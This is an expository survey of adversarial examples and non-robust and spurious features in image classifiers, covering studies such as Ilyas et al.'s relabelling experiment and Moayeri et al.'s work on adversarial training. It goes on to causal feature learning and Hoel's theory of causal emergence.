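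A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose these run from 0 to 1, a linear classifier's weights all have the same size, and the image is at a distance of 0.5 from the decision boundary. An adversary can cross the boundary by changing each number by 0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.009, or about two steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Random noise that changes each number by about 0.5, half the full range, crosses it in only 16% of draws. If the noise vector is ten times as long as the adversary's step, fewer than one draw in 50 million crosses it. Drawing more random samples is therefore an impractical way to find the worst case.

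Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the √d rule for linear classifiers, up to a constant factor, and extended it to curved boundaries that are nearly flat close to the image. If an adversary can pick the best step within m randomly chosen directions, the factor becomes √(d/m), so an adversary restricted to 1% of the directions needs a step only ten times the shortest one. In four image classifiers, the average step was within 10% of this prediction for every m they tried, down to 1% of d. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived the same √d scaling for two common types of random noise and reported that such estimates also accurately predict the robustness of deep networks.

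### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned the distinction into definitions. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature f be any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is *ρ-useful* if the average of y·f(x) over the data is at least ρ, for some ρ above zero. It is *γ-robustly useful*, or robust for short, if

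E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

for some γ above zero, where the minimum is over all the perturbations δ that the adversary may apply to that image. A useful feature is *non-robust* if the adversary can push this average below zero, so that the feature points to the wrong label.

A made-up example shows how a feature can pass a random-noise test and fail this one. Suppose that each of an image's 3,072 numbers varies at random with a standard deviation of 1, and that one label shifts each number up or down by 0.05 in a fixed pattern, while the other label shifts each number the opposite way. A single number indicates the right label only 52% of the time. But if we flip the sign of every number that the first label shifts down, then add up all the numbers, the sign of the total is right 99.7% of the time, and the scaled total is 0.94-useful.

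Random noise that doubles the variance of every number lowers the accuracy only to 97.5%. An adversary who shifts each number against the pattern by 0.1, a tenth of the noise's typical size, makes the total wrong 99.7% of the time. This shift lowers the average of y·f from 0.94 to −0.94.

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, regardless of how easily an adversary could reverse that feature. *Adversarial training* instead perturbs each training image in the most damaging way the researchers allow and trains the classifier to label the result correctly.

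### Training on images with the wrong labels

To find out whether real photographs contain useful features of this fragile type, Ilyas and colleagues trained a second network on nothing else. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on a collection of photographs.
2. Choose a target class for each training photograph, and perturb the photograph slightly until the classifier assigns it to that class.
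3. Label the perturbed photograph with the target class. A picture that still looks like a dog may now have the label "ship".
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on clean photographs with their correct labels.

They did this with CIFAR-10 and with a version of ImageNet reduced to a few broad classes. In one version of the experiment, they chose the target classes at random. In the other, they gave each true class a fixed wrong class as its target, so the target for every dog image, for example, was "frog".

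| Training data | CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean test images | Reduced ImageNet, accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network classified 63.3% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Because the targets were random, what a person sees in a training picture was practically useless for predicting its new label, so the network had to learn from the perturbations. The patterns that the perturbations add must therefore also occur in real pictures of the target class. If they had been quirks of the first classifier, learning them would not have helped with clean photographs, which don't contain them.

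The version with fixed wrong classes is harder to pass, because a network that learned the visible shapes would label every clean dog a frog and do worse than guessing. It is also the better control. Gabriel Goh showed that with random targets, the perturbations also slightly alter robust features, and that this alone gives a small amount of accuracy. With fixed targets, a network that relied on robust features would predict the wrong class.

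The same idea explains why a perturbation computed for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures, and the first network's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those pictures.

A perturbation can fool a network without using such features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a network trained on them learns nothing useful about clean images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that useful non-robust features exist and that networks will learn to use them in ordinary training.

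### Later tests

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment, again with accuracy well above chance, and then separated the two sorts of perturbation. To do this, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. If a perturbation changes the copies' average output about as much as swapping in a clean image of the target class would, it has probably altered features that all the copies use. If it hardly changes their output, they call it an *adversarial bug*, a weakness specific to one network. Many of the successful weak attacks were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly altered shared features.

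They also applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. After these changes, 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label. Only 3.9% of the images designed not to fool other networks did, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. These mild random changes therefore remove most of the bugs and leave the predictive patterns intact, whereas a worst-case test would reject both.

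A companion experiment from 2019 has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues built a "robustified" training set by altering pictures so that they contained mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. They reported that ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255, such a classifier had only 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They found that the robustified pictures still contain non-robust features.

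The most detailed new test of the relabelling result comes from medicine. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five collections from MedMNIST, a set of small medical images that includes X-rays, ultrasound pictures and microscope slides. They changed each pixel value by at most 4/255 and chose the target labels at random. Networks trained only on the relabelled images scored well above chance on all five collections, including 59.2% on the tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 81.6% on the pneumonia X-rays (chance is 50%).

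Mouton and colleagues also measured what a classifier loses by avoiding such features. They compared classifiers from ordinary and adversarial training, testing each on clean images and on images altered by blur, contrast changes, Gaussian noise, file compression and similar damage.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, clean | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, damaged | 24.9% | 45.8% |
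| Retinal scans, clean | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, damaged | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points on clean images and raised it by 8 to 33 points on damaged ones, except for the pneumonia X-rays, where it did not help. So the fragile features improve predictions when images resemble the training data, but they tend to fail under fairly ordinary changes as well as adversarial ones. The figures for damaged images are averages over many types of damage, so they do not isolate the effect of random noise. Mouton and colleagues add that they used small images and one type of network, and that training on damaged images might have narrowed the gap.

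Fragile features can also mislead a classifier on unperturbed images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test photographs on which ordinary networks do worse than adversarially trained networks, and traces the errors to non-robust features.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested robust and non-robust features in methods that learn without labels by matching different views of a picture, filling in its hidden parts or removing noise from it. Non-robust features were of little use there, while robust ones transferred well. Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts specific to learning from labels. The relabelling result still holds, since it concerns information about the label, but this finding weakens the case for treating non-robust features as a general description of what a picture contains.

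### Models that ignore changes of meaning

Demanding more robustness does not solve the problem, because a classifier can also be stable when it should change its answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with an invertible network, which converts an image into a list of numbers without losing any information. Some of the numbers are the class scores, and the rest do not affect the classification.

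The researchers combined the class scores from one image with the disregarded numbers from another, and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image, yet the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network was about as accurate as standard classifiers of its time, with an error of 29.5% against 28.7% for the widely used VGG19. ResNet152, an ordinary network, showed the same weakness when they searched for such images by gradually adjusting a picture.

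Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for getting enough information about the label into its scores. Once a few cues suffice, nothing encourages the network to use the others. The information bottleneck has the same property if Y is the label, because a compression that keeps one sufficient cue and drops the redundant ones counts as good. Jacobsen and colleagues propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the disregarded numbers, and penalising the network when that classifier succeeds.

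Adversarial training can make such invariance worse. Jacobsen (2019) first reported this in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested it against human judgement in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They altered handwritten digits so that a person would read them differently, for instance turning a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. An automatic method took each digit, found the most similar training image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and made the original more like it within a fixed limit. It produced 100 altered digits for each limit. Forty people then labelled a random selection of altered and unaltered digits.

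The table shows how often at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. It also shows the models' agreement with people on only the images whose label people had changed.

| Permitted change (brightness from 0 to 1) | People chose a new label | Undefended network agreed with people | Five robust models agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 27–58% |
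| All pixels, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0–19% |
| All pixels, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8–27% |

Every robust model agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. Not all of them were designed to resist each type of change, but the models that best resisted a given type generally did worst on digits altered in that way.

One model provably keeps its correct answer on 87% of the test digits when each pixel changes by up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits within this limit, its answer matched the original label 96% of the time but people's new label only 63% of the time. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. People gave 88% of these a new label, and the model agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is desirable only if changes of this size never alter the digit, and people's labels show that they sometimes do.

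Tramèr and colleagues argue that no simple choice of limit would avoid the problem. They altered two photographs by replacing the main object, for example a goldfinch with a pineapple, and compared each change with random noise of the same length. The noise was hardly visible, yet any limit that allows it also allows the replacement. A limit would work only with a measure of distance that places every image closer to all the images of its own class than to any other image. Anyone who had such a measure could classify a new image perfectly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class, so finding the measure is as hard as solving the original task. A researcher can't use the measure to discover the classes, because finding it in effect requires knowing them already.

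Ordinary tests missed excessive invariance because the standard digit images vary too little to reveal it. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which predicts an 8 fairly well in that collection and remains predictive under changes of 0.4 per pixel, though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the robust models agree with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

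### Alien features, shared dimensions or better training

Researchers disagree about what the fragile features are. Ilyas and colleagues regard them as real features of the world that are unfamiliar to people. On this view, adversarial examples are a human phenomenon, because people chose the similarity measure by which the perturbations count as small. The relabelling experiment is the main evidence for this view, and the greater noise sensitivity of better classifiers also fits it. If the view is right, an explanation of such a network cannot be both faithful and easy to understand, because a faithful one has to include patterns that look like static.

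*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) makes a similar case on philosophical grounds, suggesting that people may lack the acuity to recognise patterns spread finely across an image. But it also cites an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, which label a computer would give to most of the adversarial images they saw. So at least some of what the networks respond to is not completely foreign to people, although guessing a machine's answer is easier than seeing the feature.

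A rival explanation attributes the vulnerability to superposition, which makes feature directions inside the network overlap. Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 others. If an adversary activates all 200 by 0.05, with signs chosen so that the effects add up, the target receives a false signal of 200 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.5. With random signs, the signal is typically 0.035, so small overlaps that are harmless under random noise can cause a large error under attack.

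*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that as superposition formed, small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attack, but it made no firm claim that superposition explains the vulnerability of real networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis tested the link in both directions, using toy networks that store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Increasing superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and training them to resist attack reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real classifier, they could test only the second direction, and only indirectly. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. This is weaker evidence than the toy results because activations can become easier to reconstruct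 for other reasons, such as varying in fewer directions.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) make the most precise predictions, in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained networks that compress the evidence for many classes into a narrow layer, and calculated the best attack from the overlaps between the classes' directions. Attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones, compared with zero for random directions. As the networks' arrangements of features became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. They found the same structure in vision transformers with a narrow layer added before the output. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but that other causes exist.

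The two explanations differ on whether the pattern an attack adds would also help identify the target class in clean photographs. If attacks work only through interference between features, the pattern need not help, because the attack may combine unrelated features whose overlaps happen to favour the target. The relabelling result is then harder to explain. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can still learn from the perturbations because they contain mixtures of useful features, but they did not test this. One way to test it would be to repeat the relabelling experiment on Stevinson and colleagues' transformers, with narrow layers of different widths.

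Others hope that adversarial training will remove the fragile features and leave a representation closer to a person's. A 2019 result by Engstrom and others fits this hope, though Tramèr and colleagues contrast it with their own findings. Jacobsen and colleagues had easily found pairs of images that people label differently but that ordinary networks give nearly the same class scores. Engstrom and others reported that such pairs are hard to find for robust networks. Mouton and colleagues also compared the two kinds of network by mapping which pixels most affected the classification of a kidney scan. The robust network's map highlighted relevant anatomy and stayed stable under attack, while the ordinary network's map looked like noise.

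This can be consistent with robust models misclassifying the altered digits, because the two studies measured different things. Engstrom and others compared class scores and allowed changes of any size, while Tramèr and colleagues compared final answers after limited changes. A network can assign different scores to a 3 and an altered 3 that people read as a 5, yet classify both as 3.

Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as imposing a human preference about which features to use. On this view, the representation becomes more human-like partly because people chose the perturbations, so the resemblance is weak evidence that robustness by itself identifies what is meaningful. It is also hard to choose the right limit on perturbation size. Training with a small limit leaves many fragile features in place, yet in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, even networks trained to withstand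 changes of less than 0.1 per pixel failed to detect more changes of meaning than an undefended network did.

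## Features that survive noise but are not causes

Unlike the fragile features, some features resist noise well but have nothing to do with what makes the label correct. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a classifier deliberately trained to rely on such a feature. Its training set was 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

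The researchers showed people ten of the classifier's predictions, including a husky on snow misclassified as a wolf and a wolf without snow misclassified as a husky. More than a third of the people still trusted the classifier, and slightly less than half mentioned snow as something it might be using. Trust fell substantially once they saw which parts of the pictures had determined the predictions, though the sample was small.

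Noise hardly affects the snow. Suppose the snow covers 10,000 pixels with an average brightness of 0.9, compared with 0.4 for grass. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every pixel would hide the texture of the fur, but it would typically change the average brightness of the snow by only 0.005. The snow is also redundant, because it can be detected from almost any piece of the background. But a husky is still a husky when the background is changed to snow. Researchers call a feature *spurious* if it predicts the label in the training data but does not cause or define it. In Freeborn's terms the snow is a proxy, and unlike the non-robust features of the last section, it is large and obvious.

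### Noise favours the larger feature

A small linear example shows why adding noise can make the problem worse. Suppose we want to predict a quantity y that equals a core feature c, which has variance 1. A second feature s has standard deviation k and no effect on y, but its correlation with y in the training data is 0.9. Without noise, the best linear prediction uses c alone, since c always equals y.

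Now add independent noise of variance 1 to both features. The best weights become

w_c = (1 + 0.19k²)/(2 + 1.19k²) and w_s = 0.9k/(2 + 1.19k²).

The table shows how far the prediction moves when each feature rises by one standard deviation. It also gives the average squared error on clean data, first with the correlation intact and then with s unrelated to y. Always guessing zero would give an error of 1.

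| Standard deviation of s | Effect of c | Effect of s | Error, correlation intact | Error, correlation broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 1.03 |

A predictor trained with the same noise on c alone would have an error of 0.25 in both cases. When s is large, using it halves the error while the correlation lasts, but makes the predictions worse than useless when the correlation breaks. The weights depend only on variances and correlations, not on which feature causes y. Scaling the noise to each feature's spread, as Levene and Harris did, corresponds to the middle row, where the spurious feature still has three quarters of the core feature's influence.

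### Adversarial training and backgrounds

One might hope that worst-case perturbations would do better than random ones. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training often increases a model's reliance on spurious features. Their theorem concerns linear prediction from Gaussian features. The target depends only on the core features, plus noise, and the spurious features are separate from the core ones but correlated with them. If θ is the list of weights and an adversary may change the input by up to ε, the average squared error under attack is

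(1 − 2/π)σ² + (√(2/π) σ + ε‖θ‖)²,

where σ is the typical size of the error on clean data. ‖θ‖ measures the total size of the weights, and how it does so depends on the kind of limit the adversary faces. The table compares three ways to produce a prediction of the same overall strength. For simplicity it treats the two features as perfectly correlated.

| Limit on the adversary | How ‖θ‖ measures the weights | Core feature only (weight 1) | Half the weight on a spurious feature of equal scale | The same, but the spurious feature is three times as large |
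|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all the changes | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Length of the change | Length of θ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Largest single change | Sum of the weights | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

With the first two limits, spreading the weight over more features lowers the penalty, because the adversary has to divide a fixed budget among them. With the third, changing one feature doesn't limit how much the adversary can change the others, so spreading the weight helps only if the spurious feature is larger. A feature three times as large needs only a third of the weight to have the same influence. Moayeri and colleagues confirmed this pattern by minimising the formula for a model with two core and three spurious features. When they then disrupted the correlations, performance consistently fell more for the models that used all the features than for those that used only the core ones.

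Twenty ResNets that other researchers had trained adversarially on ImageNet provided a test of the prediction on photographs. Ten were trained with a limit on the length of the change to an image, and ten with a limit on the change to each pixel. ImageNet-9 pastes objects onto new backgrounds, either from the same class or from a random one, and the difference in accuracy between the two measures reliance on backgrounds. This difference was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten length-limited networks, but for only five of the ten pixel-limited ones. In the most extreme case, a ResNet50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy with random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.

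The second test used Waterbirds, a dataset where 95% of the training pictures show land birds on land backgrounds or water birds on water backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network on this dataset. All ten length-limited networks and six of the pixel-limited ones lost more accuracy than the ordinary networks when the background did not match the bird.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy in general, which complicates these comparisons. The ResNet50 with the 18.9% drop classifies 56% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, against 76% for the normally trained version. To allow for this, Moayeri and colleagues compared each network's accuracy on altered photographs with its accuracy on the originals. The ratio was roughly constant across networks for ImageNet-C, whose photographs have noise, blur and similar damage. It was lower for adversarially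 trained networks on ObjectNet, where people photographed household objects at home in unusual positions and settings. Noise and blur damage the object and the background alike and leave the correlation between them in place, so a noise test would have missed the problem found with ObjectNet.

They also added noise to the object and the background separately. On RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, noise on the object mattered less relative to noise on the background as the adversarial training budget grew. On a version of ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, this held for the length-limited networks but not for the pixel-limited ones. They conjecture that backgrounds differ less between 1,000 narrow classes than between ten broad ones, so the spurious features have a smaller scale. This explanation fits the theorem, but nobody measured the scale of those features.

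In a final experiment, the researchers tinted photographs from CIFAR-10, mostly red for five of the classes and mostly green for the others. Networks trained on more consistent tints were more accurate under attack, provided the test photographs had the same tints. This advantage was up to four times as large under attack as without one. The tint changes one colour channel by a quarter of its range at every pixel, so a small perturbation can't easily reverse it. A network can therefore become more robust by relying on something irrelevant to the class.

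### When the effect reverses, and two remedies

The theorem does not cover features that share the same pixels, such as an object's colour and shape, or training on a finite sample. It also does not explain why pixel-limited training seemed to make some larger networks rely less on backgrounds than ordinary training did.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, identify conditions under which this can happen. They measure how easy a feature is to learn by the distance between its values for the two classes, relative to their spread. They train a linear classifier, perturb the training data against it and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. If the spurious feature almost always agrees with the label and is easier to learn than the core feature, both kinds of perturbation they study make the second classifier worse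 on balanced test data. If the correlation is only moderate, or the core feature is easier to learn, small perturbations that limit the change to each feature can improve its performance on that data.

The same pattern appeared when they perturbed the data at every training step, as ordinary adversarial training does. But all their experiments used artificial data with two features and a linear classifier, partly because they had no good way to measure how easy a feature is to learn in real photographs. The results refine the earlier finding without overturning it. Whether robust training favours the snow or the animal depends on which is easier to detect and how often the two occur together.

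Other researchers try to suppress spurious features directly. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) penalises a network for aligning its representation with spurious directions and rewards it for using core ones. The paper reports better accuracy than other methods on the worst-classified group, such as water birds over land, for both images and text. According to the paper, the method can also work without bias labels if another procedure infers the groups. Either way, the method needs information about which direction is spurious, which noise robustness does not provide.

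*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) instead fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, from the Llama and Qwen families, on examples of many different spurious correlations. As training covered more correlations, both models did better on kinds they had not seen but worse on ordinary examples. The paper suggests that the models may have been relying on shortcuts to answer some of the ordinary examples correctly.

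### Grouping images by what happens when someone changes them

All these methods learn from associations. A causal test determines what would happen if someone changed the feature and left everything else alone. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) uses such changes to define macro-variables. It starts with images I and a behaviour T that follows them, such as whether a neuron fires or a person presses a button.

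The *observational partition* puts two images in the same group if P(T|I) is the same for both, so seeing either one leads to the same prediction of T. The *causal partition* groups images by P(T|do(I)), the probability of T when an experimenter sets the image and nothing else. (Chalupka and colleagues write man(I) instead of do(I), and keep "do" for changes to macro-variables.) The *visual cause* of T is the variable whose value is the causal group an image belongs to.

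In their running example, a hidden variable H is on half the time. When H is on, it adds a vertical bar to the image and makes T more likely. A second hidden variable adds horizontal bars, which themselves make T more likely. Suppose the probability of T is 0.1, plus 0.5 if there is a horizontal bar, plus 0.3 if H is on.

| The image contains | Probability of T when someone observes it | Probability of T when someone creates it |
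|---|---|---|
| No bar | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| A vertical bar | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| A horizontal bar | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Drawing a vertical bar by hand does not switch H on. H still contributes 0.3 half the time, or 0.15 on average, with or without the bar. There are four observational groups but only two causal ones, and the visual cause is the presence of a horizontal bar.

A pixel-noise test can't distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones, where a bar is a complete row or column of black pixels. If the image has 10 × 10 pixels and noise flips 5% of them, a bar of either kind remains unbroken with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. Rotating the image by 90 degrees turns one kind into the other, so every noise test that treats all pixels alike must give them the same score.

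The *causal coarsening theorem* states that in almost all systems of this type, images in the same observational group are also in the same causal group. Merging observational groups, as in the table, then gives the causal partition without splitting any group. Exceptions require an exact coincidence. If H and the horizontal bar each added 0.4, an image with only a vertical bar and one with only a horizontal bar would both have an observed probability of 0.5. If someone created these images by hand, their probabilities would be 0.3 and 0.7, respectively. Such a coincidence would have probability zero if someone picked the system's probabilities at random.

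In practice, a researcher needs only one experiment per observational group. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels, but four experiments are enough here. The researcher shows one image from each group, measures T, labels every image in that group with the result and trains a network on the labelled images.

With real data, a researcher might still merge two observational groups that have different causal effects if their probabilities are nearly equal and there are too few observations to tell them apart. It takes about 20,000 observations of each kind of image for the difference between a probability of 0.50 and one of 0.51 to reach two standard errors.

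The experiments are still necessary. In the bar example, observation provides the four groups but doesn't show which ones to merge. If vertical bars were the cause and the hidden variable produced horizontal ones, the observed probabilities could be the same. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) summarises the theorem as showing that one can almost always learn the causal grouping from observation instead of experiment, which is too strong for this example.

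Chalupka and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated images of bars and trained a network to find the smallest change to an image that would alter T. At first, almost 40% of its changes failed. After twenty rounds of testing changes and learning from the results, about 6% failed, and the network altered horizontal bars but not vertical ones.

The choice of T matters as much as the choice of Y did for the information bottleneck. If T is the name a person gives the animal, snow is not a cause, because people would still recognise a husky on snow. If T is the output of the classifier trained on wolves and huskies, snow is the cause, and the procedure should find it. A researcher who wants to know what a network responds to should use the network's output as T, although this will not show whether the network responds to the right thing.

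Chalupka and colleagues point out that standard image collections are already causal data in one respect, since people chose the labels by looking at the pictures. This did not help the wolf classifier, because its training set contained no husky on snow and so nothing in the data separated the two features.

Later papers extend the method. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) groups effects as well as causes and proves a version of the theorem for both together. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) handles continuous variables by dividing their values into bins, so the analyst must also choose a resolution. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning* (2016) applies the approach to wind and sea-surface temperature. Nobody can set the winds over an ocean, so the macro-variables found there are observational, and some of their distinctions may have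 no causal significance.

*Learning Macro Variables with Auto-Encoders* (Sridhar, Elmoznino and Swaroop, 2023) introduces DeepCFL, a neural-network version of causal feature learning. The paper defines a macro-variable as something simpler than its micro-variable that shares information with it and has a simple relation to other macro-variables. Two autoencoders compress two sets of micro-variables, and a simple function predicts one compressed version from the other. The method divides the prediction error by the variance of the target, since otherwise the network could reduce the error by shrinking the target towards a constant. A poster on the same method, *Learning macro variables using Auto encoders* (Swaroop, Elmoznino and Sridhar), illustrates it with pairs of digit images, where the right macro-variable is the identity of the digit.

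DeepCFL recovered the known macro-variables in artificial tasks and avoids the fixed, discrete groups of the earlier method, but its definition of a macro-variable does not involve interventions. The snow would therefore also qualify, because it is simpler than the pixels, shares information with them and predicts "wolf" by a very simple rule.

### Hoel's causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses interventions for a different purpose, to find the scale at which a system's causal relations are strongest. Hoel (2016) argues that a coarse description of a system can be more informative than a complete one, and calls this *causal emergence*. His measure, *effective information*, is the mutual information between a system's current state and its next state when the current state is set to each possible value equally often. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey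 of the field, gives statistical mechanics as a typical case, in which thermodynamic laws have a stronger causal effect than the motion of molecules.

Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves to one of those three with equal probability. From D, it stays in D. If we set it to each state equally often, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four, so its entropy is 2 bits. Given the starting state, the entropy of the next state is log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits for A, B and C and zero for D, an average of 1.19 bits. The effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

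Treating A, B and C as a single state leaves two states, and the system always stays in whichever one it starts in. Setting the system to each state half the time gives 1 bit. The coarse description scores higher because it omits the distinction among A, B and C, which is lost after one step. On his website, The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel compares this to error correction, in which a suitable encoding protects a message from noise.

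This is consistent with the rule that a macro-variable can't contain more information than its micro-variables, because the interventions have changed. Setting each coarse state half the time means setting D half the time and A, B and C a sixth of the time each. The table gives the mutual information for both descriptions under both sets of interventions.

| | Each of the four states equally often | D half the time, the other three a sixth each |
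|---|---|---|
| All four states | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| A, B and C grouped | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |

Under the same interventions, the two descriptions are equally informative. The gain from 0.81 to 1 comes entirely from choosing D more often. Grouping is still useful because two states are as informative as four, but the extra information does not show that the group has causal powers its members lack.

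### The objection from ambiguous interventions

Frederick Eberhardt, who helped develop causal feature learning, and Lee raise two further objections in *Causal Emergence* (2022). First, Hoel's measure can merge states with different effects, which makes setting the merged state ambiguous. They compare this to total cholesterol, which combines two substances that affect heart disease differently, so the effect of raising the total depends on which substance one raises.

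In a made-up system, an animal is alive in states A and B and permanently dead in state C. From A, the system stays in A 70% of the time and moves to B 30% of the time. From B, it moves to A 40% of the time, stays in B 40% of the time and moves to C 20% of the time. Grouping A and B raises the effective information from 0.748 to 0.758 bits, so the grouping is better by this measure. But the animal's chance of dying in the next step is zero from A and 20% from B. Hoel's definition gives the grouped state the average, 10%, which is wrong for both A and B.

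The second objection is that grouping the states and leaving out an intermediate step give different results depending on which we do first. If we group A and B first, the chance of death over two steps is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If we first work out two steps of the full system and then group, it is 17%. The order should not matter for a description meant to hold at several scales.

Eberhardt and Lee argue that if the equal weights express an investigator's ignorance of whether the system is in A or B, an investigator who knows more should be free to use other weights. There would then be many admissible coarse descriptions, and no single one would emerge from the system. They also constructed examples in which the measure merges states with very different effects.

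### The 2025 revision

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledges the criticism of uniform interventions and bases the theory on two quantities instead of effective information. He finds these quantities in most existing measures of causation. *Sufficiency* is the probability of the effect given the cause. *Necessity* is 1 minus the probability that the effect would occur without that cause. The temperature of a room is necessary for a thermostat to read 20°C, but the exact positions of the room's molecules are not, because many other arrangements would give the same reading.

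One version of the new score, based on entropies, is the effective information divided by log₂n, where n is the number of states, so the maximum is 1 at every scale. Hoel then follows a path from the finest description to a coarse one and credits each step with the increase in the score. For the four-state system, the score is 0.41 at the finest scale, 0.58 after grouping A and B, and 1 after adding C to the group, so the two steps contribute 0.17 and 0.42. This removes the need to pick one best scale, and a system whose causal contributions are spread over many scales counts as more complex.

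The revision also discards groupings that fail a test of consistency with the dynamics of the underlying states. This should exclude grouping A and B in the cage, because the chance of death depends on which of the two the system is in. The test is a substantial answer to the objection about ambiguity, and also to the one about order, because both orders give the same result if all members of a group have the same chances of moving to each other group.

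Hoel still uses uniform interventions. He argues that a causal analysis should treat all the states at a given scale as equally available alternatives. If a device keeps copying its own value, 0 or 1, and that value has always been 1, the observed data can't show that a 1 now is necessary for a 1 later. Setting the value to 0 half the time and to 1 half the time does show this. That is a good reason to intervene, but it doesn't show that the weights must be equal. In the four-state system, the weights still account for part of the rise in the score, and the rest comes from dividing by 1 bit instead of 2.

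Causal feature learning needs no such weights. It would group A, B and C in the four-state system because they have identical effects, and it would keep A and B apart in the cage. Chalupka and colleagues note another difference. An earlier version of Hoel's theory assumes that all the data come from interventions, so it doesn't need to distinguish causes from hidden common causes such as H. Under their own criterion, though, two states that lead to death with probabilities of 20% and 20.1% would remain separate because their effects differ. A researcher who wants a usable number of macro-variables has to decide how large a difference to ignore.
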